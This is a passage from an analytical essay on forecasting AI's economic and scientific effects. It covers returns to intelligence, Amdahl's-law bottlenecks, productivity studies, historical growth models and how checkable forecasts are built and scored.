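| Jobs that AI can do entirely on its own | Grow from almost none to many | Stay few, while the tasks within jobs change |
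| Effect of self-improving AI outside laboratories | Large within a few years | Gradual, over decades |

A forecaster can treat AI as a tool on some questions and as a new intelligence on others. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining the two views can produce an inconsistent mix, but they also say that readers can accept their economic argument without their safety argument. Thompson roughly does this, since he finds the labour market consistent with AI being a normal technology but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

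Kapoor and Narayanan agreed in their May 2026 reply to Thompson that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of getting an organisation to adopt AI. They think the danger depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around a new AI system, while a criminal could start using it the day it comes out. A forecast about hospitals can therefore reasonably start from the slow spread of electricity, but a forecast about cyberattacks should start from what the newest models can do.

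## Converting more intelligence into results

A forecaster who knows how fast AI is improving also needs to know how much each improvement adds to results. Altman claimed in *Three Observations* that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", so he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

### Altman's claim without the word "intelligence"

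To test the claim, we can use Altman's own rule that intelligence, I, is the logarithm of resources, R:

I = log₁₀ R

If value V grows exponentially with intelligence, then for some constant k

V = 10^(k × I) = R^k

So "exponential in intelligence" means "a power of resources, R". "Super-exponential" means that value eventually outgrows 10^(k × I) for every k, and therefore outgrows every power of R. That is a claim about how value depends on resources, and it can be stated without mentioning intelligence.

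The claim is extremely strong. For example, the formula V = 10^(I²) satisfies it, and gives values of 10, 10⁴, 10⁹ and 10¹⁶ for resources of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If the values are in dollars, the last is nearly a hundred times the world's yearly economic output. Other formulas that satisfy the claim grow more slowly at first, but under all of them the gain from another tenfold increase in resources eventually exceeds any limit, which no finite economy can sustain.

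Altman may have meant something looser, and his conclusion about investment requires only that value grow at least in proportion to spending, so k must be at least 1. Exponential growth alone doesn't justify the investment. If k is 0.5, value still grows exponentially with intelligence, but spending 100 times as much brings only 10 times the value, and at some point further investment loses money.

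We can estimate k by dividing the logarithm of the growth in value by the logarithm of the growth in resources. Fortune reported in November 2026, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, or about 12-fold. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If Anthropic's resources also tripled while its revenue grew 12-fold, k was about 2.3, but if they grew 12-fold too, k was only 1.

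Revenue growth has since slowed to 47 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If resources tripled over that year, k would be about 1.4. That is still above 1, but Altman's claim requires k to keep rising. Revenue growth is weak evidence either way, because a company can also gain revenue by taking customers from its rivals, and revenue isn't the same as value to society.

In the wider economy, the early effects were small. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a 2025 working paper by the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu, cites a survey from late 2024 in which American users of generative AI reported saving 5.4 per cent of their working time, or 1.4 per cent averaged over all workers. It also cites Danish data showing savings of about 3 per cent for users. These figures are too old to be much of a guide to today's agents, but they show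 that impressive models can coexist with modest gains.

### Planes without pilots

Amodei offered a better way to think about the problem in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists use "marginal return" to mean how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine if everything else stayed the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots. Amodei suggested similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

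Answering this question doesn't require a unit of intelligence. A company can give the same project to a weaker and a stronger model and compare the results.

Amodei listed five things that can limit the returns to intelligence. The outside world has its own speed, so cells grow no faster for a more intelligent scientist, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very intelligent AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than humans can. People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, the laws of physics limit what is possible.

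Despite this list, he expects high returns in biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. He gives two reasons: the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and many could have come years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

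Both reasons are suggestive but not conclusive. Successful scientists also get more money and better students, which would help them succeed again even if skill mattered less. Some of those 25 years went into experiments to find out what CRISPR does, so greater intelligence would not have saved all 25.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a ten-year research project consists of seven years of thinking and three years of experiments and waiting. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the thinking takes 0.7 years and the whole project takes 3.7 years, which is about 2.7 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take three years, which is only about 3.3 times as fast.

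This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised for computers with several processors:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. The first tenfold improvement in thinking saves this project 6.3 years, and all later improvements can save at most another 0.7 years.

According to Google DeepMind, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Google's AI system Co-Scientist without revealing the team's unpublished answer. Within two days, it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top.

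Co-Scientist took two days to produce a hypothesis that the team had spent most of a decade reaching and proving. Having the hypothesis at the start would have saved them years, but they would still have had to do the experiments that confirmed it. Most of a decade is well over a thousand times as long as two days, but that ratio overstates how much AI could have sped up the research as a whole.

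Amodei's best-known forecast is that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, even if thinking took no time, everything else could take at most a tenth of the time the whole process takes now for that speed-up to happen. If experiments and trials take more than that today, AI would have to shorten them too.

### Intelligence saturation

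Kording and Marinescu apply the same idea to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part, such as a kitchen and a cook's hands, and an intelligence part, such as the recipe. Better recipes help up to a point, but, as far as they know, no recipe makes food dramatically more enjoyable. They call this limit *intelligence saturation*.

Their model uses a standard formula from economics. If both parts are equally important, it is

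output = (½ × physical^ρ + ½ × intelligence^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = 1 − 1/σ, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, expresses how easily one part can replace the other. Kording and Marinescu set σ to 0.6, which makes ρ equal to −⅔. Raising a very large number to the power of −⅔ gives almost zero, so as intelligence grows without limit, its term disappears. The output then approaches (½)^(−1.5), or about 2.8 times its starting value.

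The table shows how much depends on σ. Physical input and intelligence both start at 1, and only intelligence grows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the intelligence | With 100 times | With unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Economists and AI researchers who disagree about explosive growth may therefore be disagreeing about σ, which nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu took their value of 0.6 from studies of how easily machines replace workers in American factories, reasoning that machines resemble the physical part and workers resemble the intelligence part. The analogy is rough because factory workers also do physical work.

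They also put intelligence on a ratio scale by treating it as the output of AI and human labour, with AI measured by its effective computing power. "Ten times the intelligence" therefore has a meaning in the model, though it is closer to an amount of AI labour than to how clever any system is.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They note that among the top 3 per cent of earners, those who earn more have slightly lower cognitive ability. They also cite a study of gifted children that rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their IQ scores were too low. These findings show that small differences in test scores between people don't reliably predict success, but they can't show what a system far outside the human range would achieve.

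### Ideas that get harder to find

Even without physical bottlenecks, research may need more and more intelligence to keep the same pace. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Kording and Marinescu report that research productivity fell by 8 to 10 per cent a year across the fields Bloom's team studied. At that rate, research effort has to double every seven or eight years to maintain the same rate of progress.

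The political writer Gautam Mukunda uses this result to argue against AI leaders' forecasts. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), he writes that the more we know, the harder it becomes to learn more. He quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who recalled in 1975 that even second-rate physicists could do first-rate work in the early days of quantum mechanics, but that by 1975 first-rate physicists struggled to do second-rate work.

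Mukunda adds that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is quick and clear, as in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting. People apply it there first, so the remaining problems are those where it helps less. Curing cancer, for example, requires experiments on living systems that can take years to respond. He therefore doubts that the power of intelligence will keep growing.

This is a good reason to expect falling returns, but they can still allow a great deal of progress. Suppose the 18-fold rise in chip research happened over 20 doublings. Each doubling then needed about 16 per cent more researchers than the one before. If AI suddenly made the research effort 100 times as large and kept it there, a doubling that used to take two years would take about a week. The pace would then slow, returning to one doubling every two years only after about 32 doublings. Those 32 doublings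 would take 13 years instead of 64.

This calculation ignores the penalty for working in parallel, and chips would surely reach physical limits before their density rose four-billion-fold. But it shows why "ideas are getting harder to find" and "AI will cause a burst of progress" can both be true. Mukunda himself cites researchers at the group Forethought who estimate a roughly 60 per cent chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one. They also assume that returns fall as software approaches its limits.

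Another weakness of his argument is that a problem's difficulty depends on who is working on it. Mukunda begins his article with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that the best mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. OpenAI's models took 88 hours. Bloom's data show that research gets harder for people whose abilities stay about the same, but not how hard it gets for systems that keep improving. However, Dirac's successors may be limited more by data than by intelligence, in which case greater intelligence wouldn't help much.

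### Removing the other bottlenecks

The strongest objection to all these models is that they hold the other inputs fixed, while intelligence can improve them. Even a perfectly skilled digger can move only so much earth with a shovel, but someone can invent an excavator. Kording and Marinescu's full formula includes a term for the productivity of the physical part, but they keep it constant throughout.

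In the ten-year project, the three years of experiments might consist of six half-year experiments. If AI chose them so well that three were enough, they would take a year and a half. With thinking also ten times faster, the project would take 2.2 years, a speed-up of 4.5, which is more than any increase in thinking speed alone could achieve.

Amodei expects this to happen more over time. He suggests that AI could find ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or help design a bigger particle accelerator. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of clinical trials, where recruiting patients is often difficult. AI could search health records for people who qualify, which now takes staff a lot of time.

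In 1903 Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda's article rightly presents this as a lesson about the importance of feedback. But the Wrights also used intelligence to get that feedback faster, by testing wings in a wind tunnel.

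New tools take time to build, however. Mukunda points out that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. Four fifths went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Even a brilliant design can therefore require enormous factories. More intelligence might still have helped, since a better way to enrich uranium might have made the plants much cheaper.

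Robots are also improving more slowly than AI models. Kording and Marinescu report that the average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing. They estimate that the price of a given AI task halves every six months. At that rate, the price of an AI task falls by the same proportion in about 14 months as the price of a robot did in 30 years.

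Lab work is harder to automate than office work. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Scientific American that automated labs are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated labs can be prohibitively expensive. Simulations could replace some experiments, but developers struggle to find enough data to train the models for complex ones.

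So AI will probably remove some bottlenecks, but at very different speeds. A forecast for a field such as drug development should name the slowest step and explain what would shorten it.

### What scientists report

Surveys give some idea of where the bottlenecks are now. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (Campus Technology, 2026) makes clear that the reported average saving of just under seven hours a week covers only those who said AI saved them time overall, so the average over all the scientists may be lower.

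Someone who works 45 hours a week and saves seven can do the same work in 38 hours, a speed-up of 18 per cent. The effect on research could be larger, because scientists said they mostly put the saved time back into research, and by one estimate research tasks take up only about 37 per cent of a researcher's time. The rest goes to teaching, reviewing and other duties. Seven more hours could then raise weekly research time from about 16 hours to 23.

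But part of the work has moved to other tasks. About 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25 per cent who said it had shrunk. Among those who saved time, 46 per cent spent the equivalent of more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. These results fit Amdahl's law well, since untested ideas accumulate when scientists can produce them faster than laboratories can test them.

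The survey relied on online panels, so it may have included too many keen AI users, as Hall notes. The time savings were also scientists' own estimates, and nobody timed their work or counted their discoveries.

AI companies' records show what researchers use AI for. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that collecting data takes 29 per cent of research time but accounts for only about 12 per cent of the sessions. Writing takes 16 per cent of the time and accounts for 32 per cent of sessions in the ordinary Claude app. Similarly, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT.

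Anthropic's report also presents scenarios, not predictions, for how much AI could increase research output. In statistics and computer science, output roughly doubles with current AI capabilities and rises at most 15- or 16-fold if AI automates every step that isn't physical. Under Amdahl's law, a 16-fold limit would mean that about 6 per cent of the work can't be sped up. Language models produced most of the measures behind these numbers.

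Some figures that sound like results are inputs. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. This measures how much the agents worked, not how much they achieved. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, which is closer to a result, but the value of those experiments depends on what they found.

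### Timing programmers and grading freelancers

A trial that METR published in 2025 gives reason to doubt self-reported time savings from AI. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected to be 24 per cent faster, and even afterwards they believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

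In an earlier trial, developers who used the coding assistant Copilot finished a small, self-contained programming task in 56 per cent less time. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that the philosophical puzzle in such results is what counts as saved time. The title refers to the efficiency expert Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

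Gilbreth saved 44 seconds on what Lijo calls the *stopwatch view*. He lost 76 seconds on the *ledger view*, which means comparing the whole job with and without the tool, up to the point where somebody uses the result. An AI draft can likewise save its author an hour but leave a colleague with two hours of finding mistakes. Productivity forecasts need the ledger view, but most surveys and many trials use only the stopwatch view.

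In METR's 2026 follow-up work, AI appeared to make developers up to about 20 per cent faster. Among other caveats, the experiment probably missed tasks where AI helps most, because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without it. Meanwhile, the best models' time horizons, METR's measure of capability, had grown from about one hour to about five, and AI's effect on developers had changed from a moderate slowdown to a moderate speedup.

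The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, according to results that Anthropic published in November 2026.

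The success rate rose more than 16-fold in about a year, but that doesn't make the agents 16 times as useful. Suppose a project takes a professional ten hours, and it takes one hour to check whether the AI's version is good enough. If it isn't, the professional does the project from scratch. The average time is then

1 + 10 × (1 − success rate)

At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, using AI takes 10.75 hours, which is longer than doing the work without it. At 41.3 per cent it takes 6.9 hours, which is about 1.5 times as fast as working without AI. At 90 per cent the work goes five times as fast, and at 100 per cent ten times.

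In this example, equal gains in the success rate produce larger and larger increases in speed, which fits Altman's claim. The last ten percentage points double the speed. The gains then stop because somebody still has to spend an hour checking. A forecaster who looked only at the first year would miss the acceleration, but would overestimate later gains by assuming that it continues.

### Money as the measure

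Some critics of AI capability scores think money is the least bad alternative. It has a true zero, and amounts of it add up, so "twice as much revenue" has a clear meaning. It is also closer to what most people care about. It is easy to see why AI doubling unemployment would matter, but hard to say why the ECI reaching 300 would.

Brock objects that price tracks demand, not intelligence. If a chip shortage doubles the price of using a model, the model hasn't become more intelligent. Falling prices cause the opposite error. If a company cuts its price by 90% and customers use five times as much AI, its revenue halves even though its models do five times as much work.

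Both objections are right about intelligence, but they matter less for a forecast about money. A prediction that AI companies will earn a certain amount in 2028 is clear, and it is useful to their investors. It becomes misleading only when someone presents it as a prediction about how capable AI will be.

According to press reports in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI by its financial results, as AI that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Altman seems to refer to such contractual definitions in a footnote to *Three Observations*, where he writes that his use of "AGI" isn't meant to change the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

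A profit test is useful because accountants can apply it, whereas philosophers might never agree on whether a system is generally intelligent. But the same system could pass or fail depending on the competition. Suppose an AI system is worth $500 billion to its customers and costs $100 billion to run. A sole seller might charge $300 billion and make $200 billion in profit. If ten companies sold equally good systems, competition could push the price down to little more than the cost, and perhaps none of them would make close to $100 billion in profit.

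Altman expects something like the second outcome. In *Three Observations*, he suggests that AI may be like the transistor, which spread into almost every part of the economy. He notes that we don't think much about transistor companies because the gains are widely distributed. If he is right, AI could fail the profit test even while transforming the world.

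## Writing the forecast and scoring it

After choosing an indicator, such as revenue or the share of projects AI can complete, a forecaster has to estimate how fast it will change. The usual method is to look at similar past cases, which forecasters call a comparison class. People who describe AI as a tool tend to choose very different cases from people who describe it as a new intelligence.

### What each comparison predicts

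In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to have transformative effects, as electricity did. They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities.

Daron Acemoglu estimated that realistic near-term adoption of AI adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That addition would shorten the doubling time of an economy growing by 2 per cent a year from 35 years to 34.

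The new-intelligence view suggests comparing AI with the arrival of humans or the invention of farming. The economist Robin Hanson worked out what a change on that scale would mean for growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a formula to estimates of world economic output over two million years. The formula combines three periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and it doubles every 6.3 years in a fully industrial economy. He also added an earlier mode for the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years.

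Each mode therefore grew about 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next one speeds up by a similar factor, the economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson described a doubling time measured in days.

This is a lot to conclude from three transitions, and the result depends heavily on the formula. When Hanson added up four exponentials instead, the same data gave a next doubling time of between about two and a half weeks and four years. His preferred formula also puts the midpoint of the change from farming to industry in 2020. At the midpoint, the economy should grow at the average of the two modes' rates, or nearly 6 per cent a year, and then accelerate, but in recent years the world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year.

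The timing is even weaker. If the industrial mode had lasted as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson conceded in a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, that the data on the early eras are pretty poor. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, who had written a heavily mathematical paper on the subject, thought the data were so bad that sophisticated mathematics might give no more insight than a verbal debate.

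Still, Hanson's forecast is easier to check than a claim about doubling intelligence, because it is about economic output, and everyone will be able to tell if the economy starts doubling every month.

The table compares his forecast with others that Karger and colleagues collected or cite. The doubling times assume that each growth rate continues.

| Forecast | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
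| Typical long-run forecast for the US economy | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Median in all five groups that Karger and colleagues surveyed | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Experts in that survey, if AI progress is rapid | about 4% | 18 years |
| Productivity in a model of the economy after AGI, by the economist Anton Korinek | could exceed 18% | about 4 years |
| Hanson's next mode | more than a million-fold | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

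Forecasts about jobs differ almost as much. If AI progress is rapid, the experts expect AI to eliminate about 10 million American jobs by 2050. Amodei has suggested that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years.

Forecasters can assign probabilities to several comparisons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Respondents forecast how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that the impact would be at the level of electricity, 24 per cent that of agriculture and 11 per cent that of the rise of humans.

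These percentages are more useful than the average level, which rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts in nine months. Silver's levels are only a ranking, so an average of them has no clear meaning. Averaging growth rates can also mislead. If someone gives an 80 per cent chance to growth of 2.5 per cent and a 20 per cent chance to growth of 20 per cent, their average forecast is 6 per cent, a rate they don't expect in either case.

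### Whether the description drives the expectation

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 to investigate why people disagree about the risk of AI. The project brought together 11 people who were concerned and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. At the start, the median concerned participant saw a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median sceptic saw a 0.1 per cent chance. After the reading and debate, the figures were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent.

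The two groups hardly disagreed about how capable AI will become. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

Each group's starting point matched one of the two comparison classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and the large mammals there died out.

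This study can't establish that the comparison produced the forecast. People may first become worried about AI and then find the comparison with extinct mammals convincing, or the people around them may influence both. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at the project's funder and members of the effective altruism community, and for both groups one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute also recruited people because they disagreed, so the study doesn't show how strongly description and forecast are correlated in general.

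Karger and colleagues came closer to separating the two by giving economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public the same written scenarios of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and can do the work of any freelance programmer or paralegal. Experts who assumed this scenario still disagreed widely about the economy in 2050. Those disagreements explained more of the spread in their long-run forecasts than their disagreements about how fast AI would improve did.

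So people who agree on what AI can do may still disagree about its effects. They may be using different comparisons, but they could also be using the same comparison and disagreeing about regulation or the price of robots.

The public describes AI in more varied ways. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked people for metaphors for AI because many find it hard to put their attitudes to a new technology into words. They note that some people call AI a powerful tool and want it integrated into the workforce, while others see it as a companion they can trust with personal problems. People who see it as a threat to their livelihoods may want restrictions. Each metaphor goes with an attitude, but a person who has just lost work to AI has a reason both to see it as a threat and to want it restricted.

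None of these studies varied the description while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do that fairly easily by giving a thousand people the same facts about an AI system, with the system called "a tool" in half of the texts and "a new kind of mind" in the other half, and asking everyone how many translators will have jobs in 2030. If the texts were assigned at random, a clear difference between the average answers would be an effect of the wording.

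Wording can also change what a forecast means without changing anyone's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Two forecasters could both answer 23 even if one thought there was a 23 per cent chance that everyone would choose "rapid" and the other was certain that progress would be ambiguous and that 23 per cent of the panel would call it rapid. The institute corrected its report.

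### The record so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders predicted for six months ahead would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

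The table shows some of the results. The row on time horizons comes from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Indicator | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Experts, superforecasters and public: 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
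| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The time-horizon forecasts are the most striking. People made them between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and in less than three weeks one new model raised the record to about the level they expected at the end of the year.

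Earlier forecasts had the same fault. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in the institute's earlier tournament on existential risk, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks.

The best-known exception is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to 75 per cent. This kind of comparison only requires that scores can be ranked. For example, if the scenario has AI reaching a certain score after 12 months and real AI takes 16, the pace is 75 per cent.

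Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can be as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20.

The second reason is a mistake about scales. Doubling works as a unit when scores are low, but a model that scores 60 per cent can't double its score. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, work for both low and high scores. Going from 2 to 4 per cent multiplies the odds by 2.0, and going from 10 to 20 per cent multiplies them by 2.25. On FrontierMath, the rise from 40 to 94 per cent multiplied the odds by more than 23, or about four and a half doublings in nine months. That progress looks much smaller in percentage points or in doublings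 of the score. Forecasters should therefore extrapolate benchmark scores in doublings of the odds, then convert the result back to a percentage.

Most of these questions depend on whether the faster trend would continue. A forecaster who got that wrong would miss many of them at once, so five misses are not five independent failures. If progress slows next year, the same superforecasters might look accurate.

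### Aschenbrenner's school grades

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. He expected another jump like that by the end of 2027, when he thought models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. He also expected them to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026.

He got these dates by extrapolating inputs. He expected compute and algorithmic efficiency to each grow by about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year, and developers to turn chatbots into agents. These predictions have held up reasonably well. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, although he was forecasting compute for the largest models. The AI Prophecy Index, an unsigned scorecard written with AI help, gives half an order of magnitude a year for efficiency, a figure it attributes to Epoch AI. Tadepalli's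 central estimate is a little lower, at 2.5-fold.

His prediction about graduates has come true at least in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that the best professors could not. The deadline for his prediction about AI researchers is still a year away. AI does much of the work at Anthropic, but people there still set some of the directions.

The school grades contributed almost nothing to this success. Without them, the forecast is that the models of 2027 will be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-2. The grades were meant to show the size of that gap, but no grade describes a system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the same year that Chollet said AI couldn't do a customer support job from end to end. The scale also has no level above graduate school. The checkable part of the forecast is the claim about AI researchers' work, which Aschenbrenner could have made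 without comparing models to schoolchildren.

### Whether slow diffusion has held

Forecasts based on the tool view have been more accurate about the economy than most people's forecasts were about benchmarks. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology sector, and that he saw no signs of faster productivity growth. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), remarks from a historians' conference that November, the speaker called the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

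Evidence about particular workers is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite an American study in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 per cent, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish researchers found a similar fall but no link to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

However, AI use has spread faster than forecasters expected. Most forecasters in Todd's review thought people would use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 per cent. Revenue was also higher than forecast.

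AI's small effects so far don't show that its effects will stay small for decades. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that impacts may arrive gradually at first. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year and the addition doubles every year. It will be 0.2 points next year, too little to notice in the statistics, and 3.2 points after five years, enough to more than double America's normal growth. Both views are consistent with the economy of 2026. Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of "decades" requires a predicted number for a specific date, such as the share of working hours that involve AI in 2030.

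The record does support their claim that technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. They point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years up to 2026 was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, agreed.

### What an accurate forecast proves

A forecast that a model will score at least 90 per cent on FrontierMath by a certain date requires only that the scores can be ranked. If we squared every score, the threshold would become 81 per cent and the forecast would come true on the same day. The accuracy of such forecasts, even those made by extending trend lines, therefore doesn't show that intelligence is a quantity.

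A head teacher who correctly predicts that 60 per cent of her pupils will pass an exam knows her pupils and the exam, but her success isn't evidence that knowledge comes in units. Evidence for units would have to come from predictions that fail if the steps are unequal. One such prediction is that steps of equal size on a capability scale always multiply a model's success by the same factor, on kinds of work not used to build the scale. None of the forecasts in Todd's review was of this kind.

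### Five parts of a checkable forecast

A forecast that others can score needs five parts: an indicator, the source that will publish it, a threshold with a date, a baseline prediction based only on the existing trend, and a separate question about impact.

Even "AGI" can become an indicator. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a system on the market that outperforms nine in ten human professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The definition doesn't specify how intelligent the system must be. Assuming most of the institute's panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists, the median expert expects the panel to reach that agreement in 2050.

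Altman's 18-month doubling can become at least three different forecasts.

**Compute.** *At the start of 2029, Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing capacity will be about four times its estimate for the start of 2026.* Three years contain two doublings of 18 months, so 15 million H100 equivalents should become 60 million. "About" needs limits, such as 49 to 79 million, which correspond to doubling times of 21 and 15 months. The baseline is a doubling every 9 months, which would give 240 million. A forecaster who trusts that trend should give a very low probability to "about four times" and a very high one to "at least four times". Altman didn't specify which he meant. Both estimates should come from the same edition of Epoch AI's data, so that a later correction to the starting figure doesn't decide the result.

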